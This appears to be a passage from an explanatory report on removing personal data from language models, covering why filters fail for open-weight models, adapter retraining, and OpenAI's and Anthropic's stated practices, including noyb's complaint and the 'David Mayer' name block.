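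For an open-weight model, a filter offers almost no protection because users can leave it out. The developer has to change the weights before release and test whether further training or rounding the weights brings the removed information back. If a request arrives after release, the developer can publish a corrected version and withdraw the old one, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

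An organisation that adapts someone else's model needs to find out where the unwanted information came from. If it came from the organisation's own fine-tuning data, retraining the adapter without those records is often affordable and leaves the base model untouched. If it came from pretraining, the organisation can filter its own service and ask the developer to act. If the organisation then distributes its adapted model, it is in the same position as any other open-weight developer.

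### What developers say they do

In public statements about personal data, developers describe blocking answers and changing future training. OpenAI has told users in its privacy policy since 2023 that it may be unable to correct a false statement about them because its models are technically complex. It offers instead to consider removing their personal information from ChatGPT's output.

An April 2024 complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb illustrates the limits of this approach. ChatGPT had repeatedly given a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking everything about him. Blocking everything would be deliberate over-forgetting, because it would also suppress accurate information that he might want people to find.

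Blocking a name can also affect other people who share it. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write "David Mayer", a name many people have. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats. It said that if people later withdrew permission, it would leave their stored chats out of future training runs, but the chats might still be part of models it had already trained and of training already under way.

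Neither company claimed in these statements to remove a person's data from the weights of a deployed model. Under such policies, the data's influence can end only when a new model replaces the old one. The developer also has to train the new model without the data, and without starting from the old weights or training on the old model's answers, because either could carry the information over.
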